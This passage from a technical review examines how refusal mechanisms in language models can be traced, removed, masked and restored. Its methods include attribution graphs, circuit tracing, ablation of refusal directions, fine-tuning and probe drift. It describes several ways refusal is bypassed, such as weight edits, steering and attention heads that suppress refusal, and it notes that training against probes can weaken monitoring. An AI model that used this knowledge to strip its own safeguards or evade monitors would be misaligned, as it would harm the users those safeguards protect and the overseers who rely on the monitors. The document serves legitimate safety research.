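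The method is also less reliable over long paths. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed the replacement model and the real model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A refusal path that crosses much of the model therefore needs to be tested separately.

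### The answer token is the wrong target

An edited model that complies might begin its answer with "Sure". A graph traced back from that word shows what made it likely, and a refusal feature may barely appear in the graph.

If a graph includes several possible output tokens, the influence score weights them by probability. Suppose a refusal feature supplies 60% of the input to "I" and 5% of the input to "Sure", which it suppresses. In the original model, "I" has a probability of 98% and "Sure" has 2%. Counting direct edges only, the feature's influence is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.59. If an edit elsewhere in the model swaps the two probabilities, the influence falls to 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.06. It falls to 0.012 if the researchers set negative edges to zero. Pruning might now remove the refusal feature, even though the feature itself has not changed.

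One remedy is to trace back from "I" in both models on the same prompt. The edges can be computed for any token, so this works even if the edited model would almost never write "I". If the path from harm features to "I" is still there, the edited model has kept the pathway and other contributions are outweighing it.

Another option is to trace back from the refusal direction, as in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. On a prompt about hugging, the feature with the most influence on refusal concerned sexual content, which suggests why a model might refuse something harmless. Tracing from the refusal direction doesn't work after a directional edit to the weights, because no component writes along that direction any more, so every edge into it is zero.

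A better target doesn't solve the problem of inactive features. A feature with zero activation has outgoing edges of zero, so the graph can't show why the feature is inactive or what would happen if it were active.

Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem with a request that hid a dangerous word in a word puzzle. Haiku began to answer, then refused in its second sentence. The graphs for the first few words showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal, and did not show why that path was absent. The researchers compared the feature activities with those on a plainly worded version of the request. Two features that might have led to a refusal were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level on the plain version. An early feature for making the dangerous item was not yet active at that point. Strengthening it could make Haiku refuse immediately, so the refusal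 pathway was intact and had been missing an input.

Inhibition can also keep a feature inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default in any conversation with a user and make it decline questions about people it doesn't recognise. When it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues found this by examining the inputs to those features as well as the inputs to the answer. An edit that strengthened a similar inhibition of safety refusals would stop the model refusing without removing anything. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution in general handles inhibition poorly.

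### Pathways that run through attention

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token, and the tokens that score highest contribute most to its output. Freezing the attention patterns preserves what information the head moved but not why it moved that information. If a feature works by changing which tokens the head attends to, the graph has no edge for that effect.

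Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a refusal feature that works this way. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions in a test set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. Features for the correct answer were usually still active on the right option, but the attention heads that normally pick out that option no longer did so reliably.

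The researchers traced this to a feature that is active when Haiku detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Together with harm-detection features, it lowered the attention scores. Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The example shows that a refusal feature can greatly affect behaviour through a route that a standard attribution graph leaves out, although the effect here was a wrong answer rather than an open refusal.

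Attention also mattered in the word-puzzle case, where features that mark the start of a new sentence seemed to help Haiku change course and refuse. Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero. When they froze attention, Haiku still refused, and the probability of opening with "I" rose from 12% to 81%. When they let attention change in response, Haiku carried on answering. The features therefore contributed to the refusal mainly through attention.

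If a researcher tests a suspected refusal pathway in an edited model while holding attention fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their perturbation experiments, the test can miss the same routes as the graph.

### What error nodes can hide

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops when it reaches one. If the transcoder misses one step between harm and refusal, the graph may trace the refusal token back to an error node and no further.

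The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace through features back to the prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, and one built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37. Even in the better graph, more than a third of the influence came from error nodes. If the edited model scored much lower than the original, researchers would have reason not to treat a missing path as evidence that the refusal pathway is gone.

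The transcoder's training text can also affect whether the graph shows a refusal path. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, the raw text a model learns from before any chat training. With such a dictionary, the path might be missing from the original model's graph too, so it's worth checking that it appears there before drawing conclusions from its absence after the edit.

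A transcoder trained on the original model can make a missing pathway look present. Suppose a refusal feature still fires in the edited model, and its transcoder output adds 3 along the refusal direction r̂. The edited MLP writes nothing along r̂, so the error node must add −3 to match the MLP's actual output. The graph would show the refusal feature pushing towards "I" and the error node pushing against it, although neither effect exists in the edited model. A simple fix for a directional edit is to project r̂ out of the transcoder's output vectors as well.

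Ameisen and colleagues mention that the graph could instead be built from the model's own neurons. This would avoid reconstruction error, but attention would still be frozen.

### From one word to a whole answer

A graph covers one token, but a refusal can develop over a whole answer. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) combined graphs across small chat models' responses to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. They selected 20 responses that did not sufficiently address signs of risk or distress.

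For each response, they chose up to ten distinctive words, leaving out common words and any shorter than three letters. They built a graph for the first token of each word as it appeared in the response, even if the model being traced ranked another token higher. The token from the response was the model's top prediction in 118 of 165 graphs.

To merge the graphs for one response, they gave every node a rank r between 0 and 1 in each graph, with lower ranks for more influential nodes and a rank of 1 for nodes that were absent. With K graphs, a node's importance is

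1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)/K

Averaging the ranks favours features that matter throughout the response. If a feature has a rank of 0.1 in the graph for one word and is absent from the graphs for the other nine, each absence counts as 1, so its average rank is (0.1 + 9)/10, or 0.91. Goel and colleagues labelled only features with an average of 0.55 or below, so they would not have labelled this one.

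This method suits the search for recurring concepts it was designed for, but it would be a poor way to look for a missing refusal pathway, because refusal often depends on the opening word and the selection rules exclude "I". A researcher studying refusal would do better to choose the tokens where the original model refuses and keep a separate graph for each.

The merged graphs suggested some differences between models. In Gemma 2 2B, features for hedging and disclaimers appeared in five of six responses. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, features for suicide risk connected to features for crisis resources, but only weakly to those behind the supportive wording. The Qwen result is indirect because that model had no transcoders, so the researchers traced its responses through Qwen3 1.7B. They call all of the graphs descriptive, not causal.

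Their causal evidence comes from two other models, in which they removed a refusal direction computed from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. They tested the effect on sets of disclosures chosen to include many that the models had refused. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals fell from 19.7–31.3%, depending on the dataset, to at most 0.7%. But 9–18% of responses still offered only a referral or generic sympathy, which the study also counts as refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of every kind fell to at most 0.7%. The graphs can't explain this difference because they come from neither model.

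### Tracing a circuit through the model's own components

Edge attribution patching can also trace a circuit, without a transcoder. Its nodes are the model's own attention and MLP outputs, and an edge is what one component adds to the input of a later one. The result is harder to interpret because it has no features to label, but the method doesn't rely on a dictionary that could miss the refusal signal.

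Researchers run the model once normally (the clean run) and once with a change that removes the behaviour (the corrupted run). They choose a score m, such as the log-odds of a refusal opening. For each edge, they multiply the difference between its clean and corrupted values by the gradient of m. This estimates how much m would change if only that edge carried its corrupted value. The gradient at one point can be misleading, so a variant called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two runs.

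The highest-scoring edges form a candidate circuit C, which researchers then test in two ways:

F(C) = (m(C only) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

N(C) = (m(clean) − m(C ablated)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

In the "C only" run, the circuit's edges carry clean values and all other edges carry corrupted ones. The "C ablated" run reverses this. F, the faithfulness score, is near 100% if the circuit alone produces the clean score, and N is near 100% if that score drops sharply without the circuit.

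*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) applied EAP-IG to refusal in Qwen2.5 7B. The score was the projection onto a refusal direction computed at layer 15, summed over the prompt's tokens. The corrupted run projected this direction out at every layer. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, had an F of 98.8% and an N of 93.9% on 64 new harmful prompts.

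So a tiny part of the model is enough to rebuild the projection after it has been removed. The two researchers caution that the model may use a different process to form the projection from a harmful request in the first place.

They also tested the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which need not form complete paths, by letting the model write full answers to 64 prompts:

| Condition | Prompts refused |
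|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction projected out | 6.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges keep clean values | 95.3% |
| The 3,000 edges ablated | 20.3% |

### Restoring one coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then asked how much of the lost refusal signal depends on the refusal direction alone. Ablating the 3,000 edges lowered the average log-odds of a refusal opening from 4.943 to −9.734, while ablating random sets of edges left it between 4.55 and 4.70. With the chosen edges still ablated, they set one number at each prompt token, the projection at layer 15, back to its clean value. The log-odds rose to 4.099. The share of the loss recovered is

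(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

This shows that the later layers could still turn the projection into a refusal signal. A graph without a refusal path can't provide that evidence. But the loss came from ablating edges chosen for their effect on that same projection, so a high recovery is less surprising than it would be after an unknown edit.

The test also measured only the first token of the answer, which doesn't always predict the rest. Log-odds of −9.734 correspond to a probability of about 0.006%, yet the model with the ablated edges still refused 20.3% of prompts when it wrote full answers. A few prompts may have had much higher log-odds than this average, or the model may have refused in words that the score doesn't include.

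Goel and colleagues ran a comparable test on refusals that had disappeared without ablation. Instructions written with clinicians made models much more willing to engage with people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, and lowered the projection onto the refusal direction. In one dataset, the instructions cut Phi-4-mini's refusal rate from 35.3% to 1.7%, and adding the lost projection back raised it only to 10.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate had fallen from 34.0% to 0.5%, and adding the projection back had no effect on it.

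The instructions had presumably changed more than one coordinate, so these results don't contradict the Qwen experiment. But a failed restoration is weak evidence that the refusal mechanism is gone, since restoration failed in Llama even though nobody had edited its weights.

### Refusals that survived the projection

The Qwen study reports three different refusal rates after the refusal direction is projected out, without explaining the difference. In the experiment with 3,000 edges, the model refused 6.3% of 64 prompts. Another experiment compared two ways of building a circuit for the whole model. There, after projection at all layers, the model refused 31.25% of 64 prompts (95% confidence interval 20% to 42%). In a third experiment, with only 16 prompts, it refused none.

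Zero refusals in 16 prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 17%, so the third result adds little. The difference between the first two results, 4 refusals against 20, is unlikely to be due to chance. The unmodified model's refusal rate also varied (93.8%, 98.4% and 100%).

The paper describes a fixed set of 64 prompts for evaluating circuits, so the first two experiments probably differed in something other than the prompts, perhaps in settings such as the length of the answers or whether the projection also covered the tokens the model generated. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't say which settings were responsible.

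If the 31% holds up, it is stronger evidence than Joad and colleagues' results that a model can refuse at zero projection, because these were harmful requests, the kind the direction was fitted to. It is only suggestive until someone repeats the experiment with every setting reported.

### Faithfulness depends on the comparison

A faithfulness score is relative to the corrupted run. In Qwen, projecting the direction out at layer 15 alone lowered the average refusal log-odds from 4.943 to −4.064, and projecting it out at every layer lowered them to −12.642. Suppose a circuit on its own reached log-odds of 3 in both cases. Its F would be

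(3 + 4.064) / (4.943 + 4.064) = 78%

with the first kind of ablation, and

(3 + 12.642) / (4.943 + 12.642) = 89%

with the second. The study counts a circuit as faithful if F is at least 85%, so the same output would fail one test and pass the other. A real circuit would probably not reach the same log-odds in both cases, which makes the scores even harder to compare.

The choice of corrupted run also affects how large a circuit has to be to reach a given F. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used the same method to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the corrupted run changed only the projection onto a sycophancy direction, connected circuits of roughly 15,000 edges had an F of 77% or 101%, depending on the direction. (Scores can exceed 100% if the circuit overshoots the clean run.) When they created the corrupted run by telling the model not to be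 sycophantic, a circuit of 200,000 edges reached only 83%.

To test a claim about an edited model, it would make sense to run the same prompts through both models, using the original as the clean run and the edited model as the corrupted one. The circuit would then consist of the changes that account for the lost refusals, rather than components that respond to an ablation the editor never performed.

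A circuit can also carry an intervention without being the one the model normally uses. In a further experiment, the two researchers steered Qwen away from refusing, and its refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 3.1%. When they let the steering act through only 8,000 chosen edges, the rate still fell to 9.4%. When they kept those edges at their unsteered values and let the steering act through all the others, the rate returned to 98.4%. These tests show that the edges carried the steering, but not whether the model needs them for its ordinary refusals, because the edges still had their ordinary values when the refusals came back.

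### Different methods find different parts

EAP-IG returns one high-scoring circuit, but another method may pick out almost entirely different components. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues compared methods for ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one entry of a component's output. They looked for rows that promoted compliance with harmful requests, set the top-ranked ones to zero, and checked whether the model refused more often.

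In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows chosen by one attribution method raised the refusal rate on hateful requests to 81.4%. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer gave an average of 27.4%, so the choice of rows within each layer mattered.

A second attribution method also induced refusals, using mostly different rows. Across four models, only about 6 to 11% of the rows in each method's top 1% were also in the other's (a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6%). A row's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that it has no influence on refusal.

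Getting the same ranking every time doesn't show that it picks the right rows either. Ranking rows by their average activity gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994). But zeroing the top rows from an activity-based ranking lowered refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%, the opposite of the intended effect.

Eswar and colleagues produced refusals by weakening compliance, which shows that there are many ways to shift the balance from compliance to refusal. They conclude that refusal is redundant, with many sets of rows able to produce it, but this goes further than their evidence because they did not test whether any set was necessary. Someone editing the model could presumably shift the balance toward compliance in just as many ways, leaving most of the refusal pathway in place.

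## Do the readings mean the same when refusal was lost through further training?

The readings carry more information after further training than after a directional edit, but they are harder to interpret. Ordinary training isn't designed to zero the projection, so both a fall and an unchanged value are informative. But training can also rotate, shift or rescale the activations, so a direction, probe or dictionary fitted to the original model may give a misleading reading even if the model has lost nothing.

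### Telling a loss from a move

Two kinds of measurement help here, which Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, call anchored and comparative. An anchored reading uses the original model's refusal directions. If the columns of B₀ are k such directions, perpendicular and of length 1, the reading for an activation h is the length ‖B₀ᵀh‖. A comparative reading estimates the directions again after training, as Bₜ, and measures how far they have moved:

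drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖* / k

Here ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values. With a single direction, the drift is 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the old and new directions.

When Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few harmful examples, the anchored reading fell steadily while the drift and the attack success rate rose. They conclude that training moved the refusal directions rather than just leaving them unused. But training might rotate every direction by a similar amount, including those unrelated to refusal.

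*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models were distilled, meaning trained on text written by a stronger model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35°. In the distilled models, 38 control directions unrelated to safety turned by comparable amounts, so rotation alone is not a sign that training damaged refusal.

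Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that drift contributes to the loss of refusal. They saw the refusal direction drift during ordinary instruction training in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, most sharply in the first pass through the data. When they added a penalty that held each training example's projection close to its original value, the models kept more of their refusals. At moderate strength the penalty didn't reduce task performance, so the protection didn't come merely from learning less.

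Old probes often still work after this kind of rotation. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to its successors, and AUROC fell by at most 0.015 on two test sets. On the distilled models, the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation between the classes. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, they would have kept cos θ of it, or 0.82 to 0.86. However, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming wording.

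A probe can also fail without any rotation. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training against a fixed probe lowered its scores on both harmful and benign answers. Suppose harmful answers average a score of 2 and benign ones −2, with the alarm threshold at 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The average harmful answer no longer triggers the alarm, but the gap is still 4 and the AUROC hasn't changed. It is therefore worth checking an old probe's AUROC when it fails at its old threshold.

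Even a fall in an old probe's accuracy can have a trivial cause. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) adapted a model by training its prompt. A probe fitted under the original prompt had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 under the trained prompts. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent control would be a copy trained for just as long on data that leaves its refusals intact. If the old probe does equally badly on that copy, its failure is unrelated to refusal.

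Sparse autoencoders trained on the model before its further training need the same check. Tsatsos describes earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral 7B recovered 98.85% of the chat model's prediction loss, against 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

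### Three stages of a refusal

An early comparison of two kinds of fine-tuning shows how much the outputs can hide. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, divided refusal into recognising harm, beginning a refusal and completing it. They studied two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained on openly harmful examples and one trained to adopt a different identity. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and both versions rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5. Internally, they differed:

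| Stage | Measurement | Harmful examples | Changed identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Original model's harm probe, layer by layer | Works from about layer 14, drops sharply after layer 19 | Close to the original model throughout |
| Beginning a refusal | Average change in the scores of suppressed opening tokens, such as "Sorry" | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Beginning a refusal | Average change in the scores of boosted opening tokens, such as "Here" | +4.1 | +3.9 |

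(The averages include only tokens whose scores changed by more than 1.)

To test the third stage, Leong and colleagues forced answers to begin with a refusal of varying length. Even a 50-token refusal reduced unsafe answers by only about half compared with no forced opening. The version with a changed identity did worse. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, "I'm sorry" alone had nearly eliminated unsafe answers. A model can therefore be made to open with a refusal and still go on to give an unsafe answer, which a score based on the first token would miss.

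Leong and colleagues also looked at which layers caused the change in opening tokens. In both versions, the last MLP and attention in the upper layers strongly boosted compliant openings. MLPs around layers 18 to 23 contributed less to refusal words only in the version trained on harmful examples. The harm probe started to fail in the same range.

They conclude that training on harmful examples damages the recognition of harm. But their first stage includes both recognising harm and turning it into a refusal signal, and the probe still worked well in the middle layers of both versions. The model trained on harmful examples therefore probably still recognised harm but had trouble passing that information on. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harm signal hardly changed as they added more training of this kind.

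The probe's failure in the upper layers may not mean the information was lost, because Leong and colleagues fitted the probe on the original model. Training on harmful examples moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, so the information may have survived along another direction.

### Masked refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this training often makes them less safe. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that the training masks the safety mechanism without removing it. They mainly study two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen.

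They first showed that changing the prompt made both models safer. The Llama model gave harmful answers to 33% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Adding examples of safe answers to the prompt cut this to 17%, and adding a reminder to behave responsibly cut it to 27%. This is weak evidence of a hidden mechanism, since any model that follows instructions might become safer with such prompts.

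In a second experiment, Li and colleagues scored each weight by |W| · ‖X‖, its size multiplied by the size of its input. They did this once on reasoning problems and once on safety data, then removed the weights that ranked high only for reasoning. Both models then gave clearly fewer harmful answers, while removing a random 20% of the weights made little difference.

The random control isn't quite fair, because it can remove weights that safety depends on, while the chosen set excludes them by design. A better comparison would remove weights specific to some other skill and also spare the safety weights. Li and colleagues also chose their cutoffs using results on JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks they report, and drew their safety data from the other. The experiment makes masking plausible, but it probably overstates the size of the effect.

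Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a refusal probe and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score stayed high for most of the reasoning and fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. In well-aligned models, it fell little or rose. They traced the fall to a small number of attention heads. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%.

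Because the probe was trained to separate refused harmful requests from answered ordinary ones, its high score during the reasoning may reflect recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. Either way, the ablation is convincing evidence that the models still had whatever they needed to refuse, because they could refuse once those heads stopped interfering.

### Restoring refusal without retraining

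The weight edit by Chhabra and colleagues, which sharply reduced harmful answers from a finance model, tests survival in another way. In its simplest form, it replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + αrrᵀW

where r is the original model's refusal direction and α is a small positive number. If the layer used to write h = Wx, it now writes h + α(r · h)r. The edit therefore amplifies whatever the layer already writes along r. (The full method restricts this to the outputs that are most active on harmful prompts.)

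After a complete directional edit, r · h is zero for every input, so this simple form of amplification would have no effect. It did affect the fine-tuned models, so they still wrote something along the original direction and later layers still responded to it. This is better evidence for a surviving mechanism than a recovery that involves new training.

Chhabra and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning had changed a medical version of Llama 2 7B. At layer 13, harmful and harmless prompts were less well separated than in the original model along every direction tested, so the loss wasn't specific to the old refusal direction. On harmful prompts, the layer also wrote about a quarter less along each refusal direction. This reduction came almost entirely from a weaker signal from earlier layers, not from changes to the layer's own weights.

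The medical model, however, had only partly lost its refusals. In the standard test, it gave no harmful answers to 100 general harmful requests. It gave harmful answers mainly to medical requests (28.78% harmful answers) and under attack. The measurements therefore come from a model with a weakened refusal mechanism, and a model that answers everything might be quite different internally.

Fine-tuning also changed where the best refusal direction was. Across five fine-tuned models, the selected layer changed in four and the selected token position in four. In the medical model, the position moved from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from last. At the last token, however, the original direction still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts much better than the new one did, which a researcher who measured only at the new position could have missed. Strengthening the original direction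 at layer 13 cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the new direction cut it to 25%. Measuring along both directions and at several positions is therefore worthwhile after further training.

### A surviving mechanism or a quickly rebuilt one?

Li and colleagues' last experiment shows how hard it is to tell a surviving mechanism from one that the model has quickly relearned. They trained small additions to the weights so that each model's activations on harmful prompts came to resemble those of its pruned, safer version. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench almost disappeared:

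| Model | Built on | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | Base model | 33% | 0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Base model | 45% | 1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | Base model | 23% | 0% |
| OpenThinker 7B | Chat model trained to refuse | 43% | 0% |

The second column weakens the claim that the training reactivated an original safety mechanism. Tsatsos's list of models shows that the three R1-distilled models started from base models. Only OpenThinker started from a chat model that already refused, and it recovered no more completely than the others. Complete recovery therefore doesn't show that refusal training in the starting model survived.

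The R1-distilled models aren't a clean control, because they already refused many harmful requests before the restoration. They may have learned this from DeepSeek-R1's answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that DeepSeek-R1 itself had safety training. The target activations also came from prompts with an added reminder not to produce harmful content, so the models may just have learned to act as if the reminder were present.

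Researchers could test how quickly a model that was never trained to refuse learns to do so. They would train the base model to follow instructions using data without refusals, then apply the same restoration to this control and to the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model needs 10 examples to refuse reliably and the control needs 1,000, something useful for refusal survived the fine-tuning. If both need about 10, the quick recovery shows only that refusal is easy to learn. For a weight edit like Chhabra and colleagues', the researchers would strengthen the same direction in the control and compare refusal rates. Neither study includes such a control.

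Even then, a fast recovery in the control may be partly due to pretraining, since Tsatsos cites earlier work that found structure related to refusal in base models. The control would still show whether the later refusal training had left anything extra behind.

### When the decision forms during the reasoning

Anyone who takes measurements at the end of the prompt assumes that the model has more or less decided by then whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this assumption with 2,446 prompts and four reasoning models. For each prompt, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

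If the chain of thought doesn't affect the answer, answers from the same chain should vary about as much as answers from different chains. In the R1-distilled Llama model, the average standard deviation was 0.212 across all answers to a prompt and 0.108 within a single chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Part of the difference is an artefact, because standard deviations from five answers tend to be lower than those from 25 even if the chain has no effect.

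The results for individual prompts are more convincing. For one prompt, three of the Llama model's reasoning chains led to refusal every time and two led to full compliance every time. On prompts like this, the chain's opening sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually during the reasoning.

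No reading at the end of the prompt could have distinguished these outcomes, because the activations there depend only on the prompt and are the same whether the model then refuses or complies. At most, a probe there could estimate how likely a refusal is.

The refusal direction also depends on where researchers measure it. Directions computed from the end of the prompt generally had low cosine similarity with directions computed from the reasoning. In the R1-distilled Llama model, removing the end-of-prompt direction cut refusals on 487 prompts from 38.7% to 10.1%, and removing the reasoning direction cut them to 0.4%. In the R1-distilled Qwen model, removing either direction worked about equally well. For a reasoning model that has lost its refusals, researchers therefore need readings from the end of the prompt, from several points in the reasoning and from the last tokens before the answer,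 where Yin and colleagues saw the sudden fall.

### Expected readings

The table below gives the readings to expect in three cases: the model no longer recognises harm, it recognises harm but the link to refusal is broken, or it still forms a refusal signal that something else outweighs. These readings are inferences from the evidence above, not published results. The table assumes that researchers compare the changed model with the original on the same harmful and harmless prompts, and have checked that their directions and dictionaries still fit. If attention heads suppress refusal just before the answer, as in Yin and colleagues' models, readings at the last few tokens will resemble a broken link even though refusal is only masked.

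| Method | Harm recognition lost | Only the link from harm to refusal lost | Refusal masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the refusal direction | Little or no gap between harmful and harmless prompts | Smaller gap, though some may remain because the direction partly tracks harm | Gap close to the original, at least before the point of masking |
| Fresh harm probe | Does no better than surface cues, even at the end of the request | Works at the end of the request, may be weaker at the end of the template | Works at both positions |
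| Sparse autoencoder features | Harm features silent, refusal features silent or weak | Harm features active, refusal features silent or weak | Harm and refusal features both active, alongside stronger features for complying |
| Attribution graph traced from a refusal opening | No harm features leading towards refusal | Harm features present, but the path stops before the refusal features | Path from harm to refusal present, with stronger influences favouring a compliant opening |

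## Which tests separate a missing mechanism from one that is bypassed or unused?

Restoration tests come closest to distinguishing a missing mechanism from a bypassed one, but their results can be misleading whether they succeed or fail.

### Four claims about a feature

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) distinguish four claims that people often conflate. "Feature" here can mean a direction, a sparse autoencoder feature or a set of features.

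- *Association*: the feature's value differs between inputs that produce the behaviour and inputs that don't.
- *Control*: changing the feature changes the behaviour.
- *Sufficiency*: the values that the feature takes on ordinary inputs are enough to produce the behaviour.
- *Use*: the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature.

A successful probe is evidence that a feature is associated with refusal, and steering a model into refusing is evidence that the feature can control refusal. Neither shows that the model normally uses that feature to refuse. Saying that an edit removed the refusal mechanism assumes that it did, because losing a feature the model never used would not explain the lost refusals.

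### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li test sufficiency and use by setting the feature only to values that it takes on real inputs. They work with matched pairs: an input c₁ that tends to produce the behaviour and an input c₀ that doesn't. The feature's normal values on the two are Z₁ and Z₀, and Y(c, Z) is the average behaviour on input c with the feature set to Z. The natural contrast is

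Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of matched harmless ones, so Δ is 90 percentage points.

*Installation* copies the feature's value from the harmful request into the harmless one:

ρ(install) = (Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)) / Δ

If refusals of harmless requests rise from 5% to 50%, this is 45/90 = 0.5.

*Removal* copies the value the other way:

ρ(remove) = (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)) / Δ

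If refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 77%, this is 18/90 = 0.2.

*Downstream rescue* is a restoration test. The researcher disrupts the model at an early point, then restores the feature further on while the disruption stays in place. If Y(U) is the behaviour under the disruption alone and Y(U+R) the behaviour after restoration,

ρ(rescue) = (Y(U+R) − Y(U)) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U))

If the disruption cuts refusals from 95% to 15% and restoration brings them back to 63%, this is 48/80 = 0.6.

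Che and Li take ρ(install) as the strength of sufficiency and the larger of the other two values, 0.6 in this example, as the strength of use. They take the larger because removal and rescue fail in different circumstances. Suppose two components carry a refusal signal and the model refuses if either is active. Removing one changes nothing, but if a disruption silences both, restoring one brings refusal back completely. If the model instead refuses only when both are active, removing one stops refusal, but restoring only one after both are silenced doesn't bring it back.

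In an edited model, the edit itself serves as the disruption. A restoration can fail just because the mechanism also needed a second component that the researcher didn't restore.

### A feature that steers strongly and carries little

Che and Li's main audit concerns a feature that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. It fires on names the model doesn't recognise and seemed to make the model decline questions about them. Che and Li confirmed that strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions left unanswered from 33% to 79%.

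That steering pushed the feature to a value of about 118, though it never exceeded 31.7 on the 400 unedited questions of a follow-up experiment. In that experiment, Che and Li set the feature at a single token. At 15.5, near the top of its normal range, the share of unanswered questions went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change indistinguishable from zero. At 118, the share rose to 49.0%. So the feature controls the behaviour, but mostly at values it doesn't reach on its own.

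They also ran the tests on other features for comparison:

| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Direction from known to unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Direction from known to unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

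The last row shows that all three tests can give high values when a set of features accounts for most of the effect. The figures for the unknown-name feature come from 148 pairs and are uncertain. The 95% interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature may still make a moderate contribution.

Llama's direction shows why studies of removal need caution. Installing its value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing that value hardly changes anything, perhaps because the same information reaches the output by other routes.

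The result of a rescue test also depends on how researchers set the feature values. For the agreement features, one method matched the requested values almost exactly but had a rescue score of only 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a less exact method. The two methods changed the residual stream differently, and later layers read the residual stream, not the feature values. Anyone trying to restore silent refusal features in an edited model should therefore try more than one method before concluding that restoration fails.

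### The refusal direction as a positive control

A weak effect at natural values could also mean that the tests are not sensitive enough. To rule this out, Che and Li tested a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that they expected to pass. They fitted it on pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the projection at one layer and one token to its average for refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts (95% interval 18 to 39). The tests can therefore detect an effect within the natural range.

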